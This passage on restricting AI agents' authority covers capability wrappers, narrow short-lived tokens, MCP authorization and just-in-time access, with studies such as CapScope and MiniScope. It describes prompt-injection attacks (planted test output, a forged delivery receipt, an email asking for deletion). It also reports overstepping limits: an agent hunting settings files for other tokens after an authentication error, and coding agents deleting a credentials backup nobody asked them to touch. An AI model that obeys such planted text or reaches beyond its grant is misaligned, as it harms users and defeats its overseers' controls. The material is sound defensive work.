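The wrapper is an attenuated, or narrower, version of the controller. It cannot reconnect a machine or change its settings. Its two operations take no machine name because the gateway fixed the machine when it built the wrapper. Planted text can still lead the agent to call `isolate()` at the wrong moment, but the agent cannot use the call to target another machine, such as "command post".

To be able to take the power back, the gateway adds a forwarder:

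```
make_revocable(target):
    forwarder = object:
        status():   return target.status()
        isolate():  return target.isolate()
    revoker = object:
        revoke():   target = NOTHING
    return forwarder, revoker

isolator = make_isolator(controller, id_of_server_417)
for_agent, for_officer = make_revocable(isolator)
```

The forwarder and the revoker share the variable `target`, which no other object can access. Miller's thesis, *Robust Composition*, calls such objects facets and illustrates them with a counter that one object can only raise and another only lower. The agent's side gets `for_agent` and the duty officer keeps `for_officer`. After the officer calls `revoke()`, every call through the forwarder fails. If the agent has passed the forwarder to a second agent, that agent loses access too, because both use the same object. A server that has already been isolated stays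 isolated until someone reconnects it.

Both objects depend on the controller returning only plain data. If `status()` returned an object containing a reference to the controller, the agent could use that reference to bypass the wrapper. Reviewers can miss such leaks, which is one reason to use formal proof. Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017), in *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*, developed a method for proving that wrappers of this kind enforce their restrictions against untrusted code, starting with one that lets other programs read a value but not change it.

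### Three objections and what the replies concede

Forwarders make it possible to withdraw access granted through a capability, which critics have long claimed can't be done. David Redell described them as early as 1974. But Miller, Yee and Shapiro concede that capabilities are "not literally revocable", since the agent keeps its reference to the forwarder, which no longer passes on its requests. Alice also has to plan ahead, because if she gives Bob a direct reference to Carol, only Bob can give it up. Forwarders complicate investigations too, because a list of everything with a direct reference to the controller would include the gateway's wrapper but not the agent that used it.

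Miller and colleagues dispute another claim, that capabilities spread without limit because anyone who has one can pass it on. They point out that Alice can pass a reference to Bob only if she can reach Bob. You can therefore confine a program by starting it with no references to the outside. Miller and Shapiro compare this to buying a pocket calculator from a manufacturer you don't trust. It may give wrong answers, but you can see that no wires come out of it. KeyKOS, an operating system that Hardy helped build, confined programs this way.

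Two programs that can exchange references can share any access they have. Even if they can exchange only text, each can use its access on the other's behalf. If Alice can read a file and Bob can't, for example, she can send him a copy. Miller and Shapiro say that Bob then has authority to read the file without having permission. Permission covers what a program can do directly, while authority also includes what it can get others to do.

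This matters a great deal for AI agents, which mostly communicate in text. Suppose one agent on the base reads logs and another has the forwarder for server 417. The log reader can't call `isolate()`, but it can write "isolate the server now" to the other agent, which may comply. Under Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's rule for AgentCap, the token system from the previous section, agents may exchange messages without gaining any right to use each other's tokens. The rule prevents the log reader from using the other agent's token. The other agent can still use its own token on the log reader's advice, unless the policy engine refuses the call on other grounds.

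The last objection concerns secrecy levels. Under the usual military rules, a program may read only material at or below its own level and write only at or above it, so that secrets can't flow downward. In 1984 Earl Boebert described an attack on a capability system that tried to enforce these rules. Alice, at the low level, has a capability to write to a low file, and she stores the capability in that file. Bob, at the high level, may read low files, so he can take the capability from the file and use it to copy high secrets there.

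Miller and colleagues accept that the attack works wherever a capability can travel as ordinary data. Most capability systems keep capabilities apart from data and require a separate permission to read each. If no permission allows capabilities to move between the levels, Bob gets only data when he reads the file. Miller and Shapiro build a one-way channel on the same principle. Its writing end accepts only whole numbers and its reading end only returns them, so Alice cannot put a capability into it. Their analysis leaves out hidden channels, such as signaling through the timing of a program's actions.

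The USENIX Security conference rejected the paper, as Miller (2003) announced in *Notice of New Thread*. In a mailing-list thread that borrowed the paper's title, Frantz (2015) answered a reader, Jerry Leichter, who thought that the paper "cheats a bit" by meeting each complaint with an extension to the model. That criticism seems unfair on revocation, since the forwarder is an ordinary program and needs no extension. It is fairer on secrecy, where the reply depends on which systems count as capability systems. Miller and colleagues say that the true model uses object references. They grant that the complaints about revocation and confinement are correct for a model in which capabilities are like door keys, which people can copy and give to anyone. Most tokens that web services issue today are closer to keys than to object references.

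### References and strings of bits

A capability is secure only if programs cannot forge or copy it. An operating system kernel, the core program that controls the machine, can prevent forgery and copying by keeping capabilities in its own memory and giving programs only index numbers, as Dennis and Van Horn proposed. The seL4 kernel still does this.

A programming language can also enforce capabilities, provided that programs can't get around the language. According to *safeL4* (2026), only the safe part of Rust qualifies, because code marked "unsafe" can make up references. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) applies this approach to agents that act by writing code. A type checker examines each program before it runs and rejects any that would leak secret data, even if the agent is trying to leak it. *LACUNA* (2026) also lets the agent's code use a capability while it runs but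 prevents it from returning anything that keeps the capability for later.

A capability can also be a string of bits too long to guess. This is the only practical form when the parties are on different machines, and it is weaker in principle. As *Strict Capabilities with a PNVI Escape Hatch* (2026) notes, a lucky guess may get an attacker the real thing, which can't happen when the hardware itself marks genuine capabilities. The risk from guessing is tiny, though. Suppose a million strings of 128 random bits are valid at once and an attacker makes a trillion guesses. The chance of hitting any of them is at most about

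10⁶ × 10¹² ÷ 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹.

Copying is a far bigger problem, because a string of bits can go anywhere text can go, including into an email or a log. Boebert's attack relies on this copying, which also makes bit strings a poor thing to show to a language model.

### What the model should see

A language model handles only text, so it can't hold the kind of protected reference that a kernel or programming language provides. Anything in its input may appear in its output, and an attacker may plant text that instructs the model to reveal it. The harness should therefore keep the capability and give the model a handle, a short label that only the harness can match to the capability.

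On the base, the harness would keep a one-row table for the agent, in which handle 1 stands for the forwarder to server 417. The model writes `isolate(1)`, and the harness looks up the row and makes the call. If text in the log leads the model to write `isolate(2)` or `isolate(command post)`, the harness finds no such row. Dennis and Van Horn's computations used their capabilities in much the same way, by position in a list they couldn't edit.

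The handle needn't be secret as long as each agent has its own table. An intruder who learns that the agent uses handle 1 gains nothing, because "1" in any other agent's table refers to something else or to nothing. A table shared by many agents needs more protection. *SecureClaw* (2026) uses random handles of at least 128 bits and returns the same refusal for every failed attempt, so that an attacker learns nothing from the errors. *DelegateGuard* (2026) also records who holds each capability and refuses a request from the wrong agent.

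A model with handles can still choose the wrong one. If the officer has granted the agent forwarders for servers 417 and 418, text in the log can still cause it to isolate the wrong server. Hardy's compiler could have made a similar mistake by writing its statistics into the customer's file, but its programmers decided in advance which capability served which purpose. A language model makes that choice each time it acts, while reading text from strangers.

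### CapScope: a separate table for each agent

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) tested per-agent tables on software repair. Its system, CapScope, works with a coding agent that splits its job among an orchestrator that plans the work, a runner that runs the tests, a patcher that edits the code and a verifier that reruns the tests.

Before any agent opens a file, CapScope gives a language model the user's request and the names of the project's files, and the model predicts what the task will need. Ordinary code turns the prediction into a fixed upper limit on reading, writing and running commands. When the orchestrator delegates a step, the new agent gets its own list of permissions. The harness drops any requested permission that exceeds the limit, then checks each of the agent's calls against its list.

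Bouras and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an example in which an attacker plants a message in a test's output. The attacker claims that a signing key has changed and asks the reader to write a new key, included in the message, into a source file. No general rule would flag this edit, because the repair itself requires writing to source files. But the runner, which reads the message, has no write permission, so the harness blocks the edit.

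The experiment used five small Python projects, each with one bug. Bouras and colleagues planted instructions in five places, such as the README and the test output, and ran each combination of project and place three times under each of four arrangements, for 75 runs per arrangement. The planted instructions asked for plausible actions, such as running one of the project's own scripts.

| Arrangement | Runs in which the attack succeeded | Repairs completed | Average time |
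|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list barely helped because the planted actions weren't on it. The shared policy came from the trusted request before any agent read the planted text, but it let through 33 attacks because it gave every agent every permission that any one of them needed. Under CapScope, the model proposed the planted action in 34 of 75 runs, and the harness blocked it in nearly all of them.

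All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that the orchestrator normally reads. Bouras and colleagues explain that planted text can influence the subtask the orchestrator writes, and therefore the permissions that go with it. So an agent that distributes authority can be a confused deputy too. They also mention grants that were wider than the subtask needed.

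On average, runs with CapScope took more than twice as long as runs without restrictions. Five runs reached the 15-minute limit, and agents often kept retrying a blocked action. Two of CapScope's seven failed repairs happened because the prediction left out a write permission that the patcher needed. The study covers one model and five small repairs, so times and failures could be quite different on a large project. The gap between 33 successful attacks and 3 is harder to explain by chance.

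Despite its name, CapScope is not an object-capability system, as Bouras and colleagues say. The model writes out a file path and the harness checks it against the list, so the file's name and the permission to use it are separate, as they were at Tymshare. If the patcher may write anywhere in the source folder and reads the planted message itself, it can install the attacker's key. Giving the patcher only a wrapper around the file that needs repair would prevent this, but someone would have to know which file that was. CapScope also doesn't protect secrets, since search commands can read files outside an agent's reading limits, and an allowed test command runs whatever code the project contains.

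### Is a PAL code a capability?

A PAL code fits the door-key model better than the object-capability one. An officer can read it over the radio to anyone, and it works for whoever enters it because the lock can't identify them. A group code doesn't identify a particular weapon either, so a crew with orders to arm one bomb could use the same code on the bomb next to it. In Hardy's terms, the crew gets its authority from the order but names the weapon itself.

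An object capability puts a resource and the right to use it into one reference, so that nobody can combine one person's authority with another person's target. A PAL, by contrast, deliberately keeps the weapon separate from the code that unlocks it. The weapon's designers could do this because the code works only at the weapon, so someone who overhears it on the radio still needs to get past the guards and reach the bomb. But someone who copies a bearer token for the network controller may need only a connection to the base's network.

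The harness can restore some of this protection. A handle, like a PAL code, is useless away from the place that accepts it, so a thief who finds `isolate(1)` in a stolen log can't use it on their own machine. The comparison fails if the thief can send text to the agent, because the agent already has access to the place where the handle works.

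## Writing narrow, short-lived credentials

The handle `isolate(1)` works only inside the harness. The network controller runs on another machine, so the harness must present a credential that the controller can check without trusting the agent. For server 417, that credential should cover two combinations of machine and action and expire at 02:30.

### A token for server 417

Many services use JSON Web Tokens, which are lists of named fields with a signature. Bertocci (2021), in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, standardized their fields for OAuth, the usual system by which services issue tokens. The base's token could look like this, with short names where a real token would have web addresses:

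```
typ:        at+jwt                (an access token)
alg:        RS256                 (how the issuer signed it)

iss:        base-token-service    (issuer)
sub:        duty-officer-7        (whose authority the agent uses)
client_id:  incident-agent        (program that received the token)
aud:        network-controller    (intended service)
iat:        1796090400            (issued 02:00)
exp:        1796092200            (expires 02:30)
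jti:        c41f09e2...           (serial number)
authorization_details:
    type:        machine-control
    identifier:  m-a93e7          (permanent ID of server 417)
    actions:     read_status, isolate

signature:  ...
```

The issuer computes the signature from the other fields with a private key, and the controller checks it with the matching public key. If anyone changes the machine's ID, the signature no longer matches. A thief with the private key could forge any token, so that key needs its own protection. The signature doesn't hide the token's contents, so anyone who finds this token can read that the base is having trouble with one particular machine.

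When the harness presents the token, the controller checks that:

1. The type is "access token", because the same issuer may also sign tokens that only prove a login.
2. The issuer is exactly the one the controller trusts.
3. The intended service is the controller.
4. The signature is valid. The controller must reject a token whose `alg` field is "none".
5. The token has not expired.
6. The requested machine and action appear in the token.

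Bertocci's standard specifies the first five checks and leaves the sixth to each service. If the planted log line leads the agent to ask for the command post, the request passes the first five and fails the sixth. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for a particular request.

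Expiry depends on the controller's clock. Bertocci's standard allows some leeway for clocks that disagree, usually no more than a few minutes. That hardly matters for a 30-minute token, but two minutes of leeway would make AgentCap's 30-second payment tokens last five times as long. The standard sets no maximum lifetime, and its sample token lasts about 245 days.

### Checking locally or asking the issuer

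Once the controller has the issuer's public key, it can make all six checks by itself, but it can't learn that way that the duty officer cancelled the token at 02:10. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardized an alternative in which the service sends the token to the issuer and asks whether it is still active. If the token is inactive, the issuer answers only "false", without a reason, so that an outsider can't learn more by submitting tokens.

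Checking every request with the issuer adds to its load, so a service may cache each answer for a while. If the controller caches answers for five minutes and the officer cancels the token at 02:10, the controller could keep accepting it until as late as 02:15. If the issuer goes down at 02:10 instead, the same cached answer could keep a valid token working until as late as 02:15.

| How the controller checks | A cancelled token works until | A good token works without the issuer until |
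|---|---|---|
| Locally | 02:30 | 02:30 |
| Online, remembering answers | 02:15 at the latest | 02:15 at the latest |
| Online, for every request | 02:10 | 02:10 |

The two columns match because a controller that can work without contacting the issuer also doesn't receive the issuer's cancellations. Richer suggests that highly sensitive systems can stop caching the issuer's answers. On the base, that would let an intruder who floods the issuer keep server 417 connected, so checking short-lived tokens locally seems better. The issuer can also send the controller the serial numbers of cancelled tokens whenever the link works.

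### How OAuth issues a token

OAuth lets a person give a program limited access to a service without giving it a password. With the duty officer at a browser, it works like this:

1. The harness makes up a random secret and opens the officer's browser at the issuer's login page. The link includes the access the harness wants and a hash of the secret, a fingerprint from which nobody can recover the secret itself.
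2. The officer logs in and approves or refuses.
3. The issuer sends the browser back to the harness with a one-time code.
4. The harness sends the code and the secret to the issuer, which compares the secret with the hash and returns a token.
5. The harness presents the token with each request to the controller.

The code passes through the browser, where other software might copy it, but a thief can't exchange it for a token without the secret. If no person is present, a program can submit its own credential to the issuer instead, and the issuer's policy replaces the officer's approval.

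### What a scope can express

An OAuth token's scope is a list of short strings. A string such as `network:isolate` covers 2,000 of the base's 8,000 combinations, even if the agent needs to isolate only one machine. The staff could define a string for every combination, such as `isolate:417`, and manage 8,000 of them. This doesn't work for payments, because nobody can list every amount and payee in advance. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) gives the example of a transfer of 45 euros to one merchant.

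Two extensions fill the gap. The `resource` parameter lets the harness name the service where it will use the token, and the issuer copies that name into the `aud` field. Lodderstedt and colleagues added `authorization_details`, which the token above uses in place of a scope string. It requires a type and has optional common fields for actions, locations, kinds of data and a specific resource. Each service can add other fields, such as an amount and a payee. The issuer must refuse a request with an unknown type or field, so a misspelled restriction produces an error instead of a broader token.

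An entry covers every combination of the values in its fields. If a program lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data "contacts" and "photos" in one entry, it gets all four combinations. A program that only needs to read contacts and write photos has to send two entries.

These detailed requests also take more work to set up. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft standard from June, proposes a way for programs to discover which details a service requires, because the 2023 standard doesn't provide one. Until services adopt something like it, a programmer has to read the controller's documentation and write the request format into the harness, which is a modest job for one controller and a few actions.

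### The Model Context Protocol's rules

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of software kits for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The current rules are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), dated 28 July, and the project expects to release the next version on 30 March 2027.

Authorization is optional in MCP. Tool servers that agents reach over the web should use OAuth if they use any authorization. Tool servers that run on the agent's own machine should take credentials from the environment (the settings a program inherits when it starts). The OAuth rules don't limit the scope or lifetime of credentials in the environment, so putting an administrator's password there would comply.

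For web servers, the client, which is the agent's side of the connection, must name the server when it asks for a token, and the server must reject any token issued for another service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server to pass the client's token on to another service. The protocol recommends short lifetimes but doesn't require them or specify a number. Its July version also tightened the checks on issuers, so an attacker who runs one issuer can't easily collect authorization codes from another.

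The rules on scope are looser. If a client calls without a token, the server rejects the call and should list the scopes required. If the server omits that list, the client requests every scope the server advertises. If a later call needs more, the server rejects it, and the client requests a new token with its old scopes plus the missing ones. MCP's term for this is step-up authorization. On the base, an agent could begin with `read_status` for all machines, then step up to `isolate`, `reconnect` and `change_settings` as problems arose. After three reasonable-looking approvals, its token would cover all 8,000 combinations.

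Silverlock recommends fixing a limit when the task starts and refusing any step-up beyond it. MCP doesn't require this. A server may work out the necessary scopes from a request's arguments, so it could demand `isolate:417`, though it doesn't have to. MCP's list of underlying standards also doesn't include the detailed requests of Lodderstedt and colleagues. Zhou and Zhang describe MCP's scopes as coarse-grained. The base would still have to make the sixth check itself.

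The November roadmap from Model Context Protocol (2026) also acknowledges that the authorization rules assume a person with a browser, while callers are increasingly agents working for someone who isn't there. Existing servers work around this with pasted keys and long-lived credentials. The roadmap includes plans for a standard way for agents to identify themselves and a defense against copied tokens.

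### Machine-hours and harm

An administrator key that works for 90 days on 2,000 machines gives a thief up to

90 × 24 × 2,000 = 4,320,000 machine-hours

of possible use. A 30-minute token for one machine gives half a machine-hour, which is 8.64 million times less. It would be a mistake to conclude that the token is 8.64 million times safer. A program that sends 20 requests a second could use the key to isolate all 2,000 machines in 100 seconds, and the rest of the 90 days would add little.

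| Credential | Machine-hours | Worst a thief could do |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator key, 90 days | 4,320,000 | Cut off the whole base |
| Administrator key, 30 minutes | 1,000 | Cut off the whole base |
| Token for server 417, 90 days | 2,160 | Cut off server 417, repeatedly |
| Token for server 417, 30 minutes | 0.5 | Cut off server 417 |

The 30-minute administrator key could disconnect the command post in its first second, which the 90-day token for server 417 could never do, even though the key looks safer when measured in machine-hours.

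A short lifetime mainly helps against a thief who finds the token late, for example in last week's log. It does little against planted text, which reaches the agent while the token still works. In that case, only a narrow scope limits the damage.

Many narrow tokens can also allow a lot of damage together. An agent that handles 200 alerts in a night might get 200 properly issued tokens, and forged alerts could lead it to cut off 200 servers. Surapani and colleagues list limits on such totals among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. The base's token issuer could at least count isolations and require a call to the duty officer after, say, the fifth in an hour.

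### Choosing a lifetime

Short-lived tokens spare staff most of the work of cancelling them. A service has to keep each cancelled credential on a list until it would have expired anyway. If staff cancel ten credentials a day, the list grows to about 900 entries with 90-day keys but is usually empty with 30-minute tokens.

Short-lived tokens have a drawback when the agent can't reach the issuer. Suppose an agent works around the clock and replaces each token just as it expires, and the link to the issuer fails for 20 minutes at a random moment. The table also gives the average time left on a token that a thief copies at a random moment.

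| Token lifetime | Chance the outage leaves the agent without a token | Average time left for a thief |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 100% | 2.5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 15 minutes |
| 8 hours | 4% | 4 hours |

Replacing tokens halfway through their life cuts the 67% to 33%, but the thief's average time rises to 22.5 minutes. Isolating server 417 avoids the problem because one token covers the whole job. If the controller checks the token locally, the agent can keep working even if the link fails at 02:01. A token that lasts as long as the job seems a sensible default when people know roughly how long the job will take.

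Military links can be far worse than this. RS256, the signing method that Bertocci requires every issuer to support, produces signatures of at least 2,048 bits. Some signals to submerged submarines carry only one bit a minute, so the signature alone would take 34 hours to arrive. A submarine or a remote outpost would need tokens that last for weeks or an issuer of its own. An on-site issuer keeps tokens short-lived, but it shares a weakness with the Minuteman launch centers before 1977, which is that the power to authorize sits next to the equipment.

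A PAL code doesn't expire, so a crew that has it can unlock the weapon no matter how long the crew is out of radio contact. The lock also doesn't need an accurate clock. But headquarters can't count on the code to lapse, so someone has to change it at the weapon to revoke it.

### Faults that normal use doesn't reveal

A badly written credential usually still lets the agent do its task, such as isolating server 417, so the fault goes unnoticed until someone tests for it or exploits it.

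Wildcard scopes are the easiest to find because the records show the same broad scope beside every request, whatever the agent was doing. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a server that advertises all its scopes and a client that requests them all, including `files:*`, `db:*` and `admin:*`. An attacker who finds the resulting token in a log can use every permission it carries. Revoking the token stops every job that depends on it, which gives staff a reason to hesitate.

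A service that skips the check on `aud` will accept tokens meant for other services. Suppose the base's issuer also serves the help desk's ticket system, where a technician has a token with the scope `admin`. Because the signature is genuine, a controller that skips the check would give the technician administrator access. Staff can test for this by sending the controller a valid ticket-system token, which it should reject.

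If a gateway forwards the agent's own token to the controller, the controller must accept that token directly, so the agent, or a thief with a copy, can skip the gateway and its checks. The controller's log may also attribute requests to the wrong program. The gateway should use its own token, and a later section explains how to exchange one token for another.

Renewal is harder to spot because every token in the log looks short-lived. OAuth issuers can give a program a refresh token, a second credential that it trades for new access tokens without anyone's approval. Renewing a 30-minute token 4,320 times gives the program 90 days of standing access. MCP requires issuers to replace the refresh token at each renewal for programs that can't keep a secret, but doesn't limit the number of renewals. Silverlock requires each renewal to recheck the task's original limits and never extend its maximum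 lifetime. On the base, the issuer would record 02:30 as the end of the job and refuse to renew the token past then. One test is to leave the agent running and see whether it can still read server 417's status at 02:45.

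## Granting access for one task and taking it back

To refuse to renew a token after a job ends, an issuer needs a record of what the job is and when it ends. Just-in-time access supplies that record. The agent starts with few or no permissions, gets what a task needs when the task begins, and loses it afterward. Under standing access, such as an administrator's password in a settings file, the permissions stay in force even when the agent has nothing to do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of several cloud platforms, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions.

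### From request to review

For server 417, the procedure could run like this:

1. At 02:01 the harness requests access for the agent. The request gives the incident number, the machine's permanent ID and the action wanted.
2. The issuer works out which permissions the task needs, in this case reading the status of server 417 and isolating it.
3. The issuer checks these against a ceiling, the most that any agent in this role may ever have. The staff set it in advance. It might allow isolating supply and office servers and exclude the command post.
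4. The duty officer approves or refuses.
5. The issuer activates the permissions by signing a token. Until then, planted text has no access to misuse.
6. The permissions expire when the controller has isolated server 417, or at 02:30 if that never happens.
7. Later, someone compares what the agent received with what it used and adjusts the rules.

The ceiling matters because it limits what a tired officer can approve at two in the morning, under a deadline, with an intruder in the network.

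Software can do part of the review. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes one permission at a time from those requested in a coding project's instruction files, then reruns the task. If the result still passes its tests, the method treats that permission as unnecessary. This could mislead the base, because permission to reconnect a machine would look unnecessary in every rerun where the agent hadn't isolated the wrong one.

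Expiry can remove permissions that were necessary when granted but no longer are, which careful granting can't do. In *CreepScope*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 workflows of four to seven steps, each step requiring one permission. At each step they counted the permissions that an agent could use but didn't need at that moment, and summed the counts. The table gives averages per workflow.

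| When the agent holds permissions | Total count | Part left over from finished steps |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the field, throughout | 117.33 | 13 |
| Everything the task needs, throughout | 26 | 13 |
| Each permission from its first use onward | 13 | 13 |
| Each permission during its own step only | 0 | 0 |

Granting permissions later cut the total but left the same 13 behind. The zeros follow from the setup, because Yu and colleagues told the system exactly what each step needed. They also ran a small model, Qwen2 7B, on one email workflow. After it sent an approved message, it received a planted delivery receipt that contained an instruction to send a second message to an outsider. The model sent the second message in all nine runs under the first three arrangements and in none of the three runs under the last.

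### Predicting permissions from the task description

Working out which permissions a task needs is easy for server 417, because the staff can list them beforehand. It is harder when people ask an agent for many different things. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether a program could predict the permissions needed from the request.

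The 600 office tasks come from Noyan's earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. A language model generated them for an invented company with six departments and a written policy. Each task's label lists the permissions it needs, from a set of 15 such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan trained a classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100, using RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

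Noyan weighted each permission by risk. Four count 3 points, eight count 2 and three count 1, so an agent with all 15 has an exposure of

4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31.

| Arrangement | Average exposure left | Exposure removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 permissions | 31 | 0% | 0% |
| Ceiling for the department | 22.35 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 4.89 | 84.2% | 21% |
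| Ceiling and classifier | 4.85 | 84.4% | 23% |

The gap between 27.9% and 84.4% is a good measure of what a company loses by granting permissions by job instead of by task. But "exposure removed" also counts permissions that the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Adding the ceiling to the classifier seemed to help slightly because it removed a permission in two tasks, even though both tasks needed the permission they lost.

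Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lose a needed permission, and average precision had to be at least 0.90, meaning that about nine in ten grants were correct. The classifier alone lost a needed permission in 21% of tasks. With only 100 test tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 30%, but even the low end fails the first condition. Noyan also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model from Anthropic, and ran both models at several levels of strictness. No setting met both conditions.

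| Model and setting | Average weight of excess permissions | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, strictest | 0.42 | 27% |
| RoBERTa, recommended | 0.53 | 21% |
| RoBERTa, loosest | 0.97 | 16% |
| Haiku, strictest | 0.67 | 22% |
| Haiku, standard | 1.12 | 11% |
| Haiku, loosest | 2.88 | 10% |

Use control fails when an excess permission lets planted text cause unauthorized use, or when a missing permission blocks authorized use. Loosening either model made missing permissions less common and excess ones more common, and the strength of a weapon's lock involves the same tradeoff. A missing permission meets the Department of Energy's definition of denial only if someone caused it improperly, for example an intruder who worded the request to mislead the classifier.

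That could happen, because the classifier reads text that an attacker may influence. Noyan warns that a poisoned task description will make it grant too much access. All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the 84.4% was measured without any attacks. The company was also synthetic, and the test used the same six departments as the training, so rates at a real company might be quite different. On the base, the harness could build the request from the officer's order and the inventory and leave out the text of the alert, which the intruder may have written.

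Noyan's last layer forbids risky combinations, such as reading a database and contacting outside websites in the same task, except in departments whose policy allows it. When the classifier ran first, this layer removed nothing further. With the classifier bypassed, it cut the ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked between 6% and 31% of their legitimate tasks. Only one of the 57 blocked tasks used both capabilities in the forbidden pair. Noyan therefore suggests blocking the second capability only when the agent tries to use it, but hasn't tested this.

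Such a check has to include expired permissions. If an agent reads a secret file at 02:05 and loses access at 02:10, the secret is still in the text the agent works from. Parkinson and colleagues would therefore count a sensitive permission as present until the session ends and the harness discards that text.

### MiniScope: permissions from a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) chooses permissions from the agent's plan rather than by prediction. The agent first submits a list of the tool calls it intends to make. MiniScope looks up which OAuth scopes permit each call and uses a solver to find the set with the lowest total weight that covers them all, where a scope weighs more if it permits more operations. The user then allows any new scopes once, for the session or always, or refuses them. The agent gets a session token, and MiniScope checks each call before substituting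 the user's real credentials. Permissions granted for the session expire when it ends.

The solver always selects permissions that cover every call in the plan. Language models did worse at choosing permissions. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the best set of permissions for 70–83% of requests, and two open models did so for 20–34%. Companies make similar mistakes when they choose permissions by hand. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations, including deletion, when its advertised reading functions needed only 32.

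The agent may already have read planted text when it writes the plan. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks for a reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterward. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope asks the user for full access to Gmail. The defense works if the user questions why a reply requires deletion.

MiniScope doesn't stop misuse within a scope the user has granted, and such misuse can happen without an attacker. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a request to tidy a folder of five files, only two of which were trash. Three of the four coding agents also deleted an old backup of credentials. Permission to delete files in that folder covers all five, so only a grant that named the files to delete would have helped.

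There may also be no single smallest set of permissions. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) generated tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For about 30% of the tasks on Microsoft Graph, which covers services such as Outlook, and 3.2% of the Google tasks, at least two sufficient sets each allowed something the other didn't. One Google task, reading a database project's description, works with either a scope that covers 286 operations, some of which change data, or a read-only scope that covers 565. MiniScope would pick the first because it covers fewer operations, but an administrator worried about sabotage would want the second, so the approval screen should show both.

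### Limits derived from a mission

A deployer can also use an AI system's mistakes to decide which permissions to withdraw. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) proposes that a defense or intelligence agency test the system on questions that resemble its real work. For each wrong answer, staff list the permissions the system would need to act on it. They then withdraw any permission that is needed to act on a wrong answer but not on the right one.

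Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an assistant with access to the US military's unclassified and secret networks and to JWICS, the top-secret one. An analyst with a secret clearance asks it to summarize 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing, and some lines have no classification marking. The assistant would be wrong to mark all of these lines top secret, mark them all unclassified, or leave them unmarked and use them in the summary. It should propose markings for a person to check and keep the lines out of the summary. Pistillo and colleagues list ten permissions and withdraw the two that let the assistant add markings to the notes and write summaries from unmarked lines. It can still respond correctly without them.

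This is one invented question, and they tested no model on it. The method also finds only the harms that someone wrote into the wrong answers. They assume enforcement, which would be difficult here because the assistant keeps permission to read everything and a gateway can't easily detect which lines a summary draws on. Splitting the job into two grants would be safer. One run could read all the notes and send proposed markings to a reviewer, and a separate run could receive only the lines the analyst may see.

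The base could apply the same idea with little effort by giving the agent practice incidents. If the agent sometimes reconnects an infected server to check whether the infection is gone, the staff should leave `reconnect` out of its ceiling.

### Access that no grant foresaw

The procedure so far assumes that all of an agent's authority comes through the issuer, but an agent can also find a credential or make a permitted call that creates one.

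Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case of the first kind, in which the company's coding agent hit an authentication error halfway through a task and began searching settings files for other tokens. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. Often that is what the user wants. On the base, however, the controller could refuse the agent's token at 02:12, and the agent could then find an old maintenance password in a backup. The controller would accept the password even though none of the seven steps had taken place. The harness should treat a refused credential as a reason to stop and ask, and the staff should search for such passwords in advance.

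*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) deals with newly created access. Suppose a task allows an agent to spend $20 renting a computer that can only read certain data. The computer arrives with an administrator's credential, but the purchase still passes the checks on price, payment and receipt because none of them examines what the agent bought. A refund causes a similar problem if the money comes back but the credential keeps working.

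Their system puts whatever the provider returns into a vault that the agent can't open. A program then queries the provider to find out what the new resource can actually do, and the system decides again whether the task may have it. If so, the agent gets a handle and never sees the credential. The decision accounts for everything the task already holds, so an agent limited to one helper machine can't collect four free ones under different names.

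In tests, the rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another test with real software containers, none of 16 unsafe attempts started an unauthorized container. Zhu and Wang wrote these cases themselves, and their proofs assume that every new resource passes through the vault. A provider that emails a password to an inbox the agent can read would break that assumption.

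### People who approve without reading

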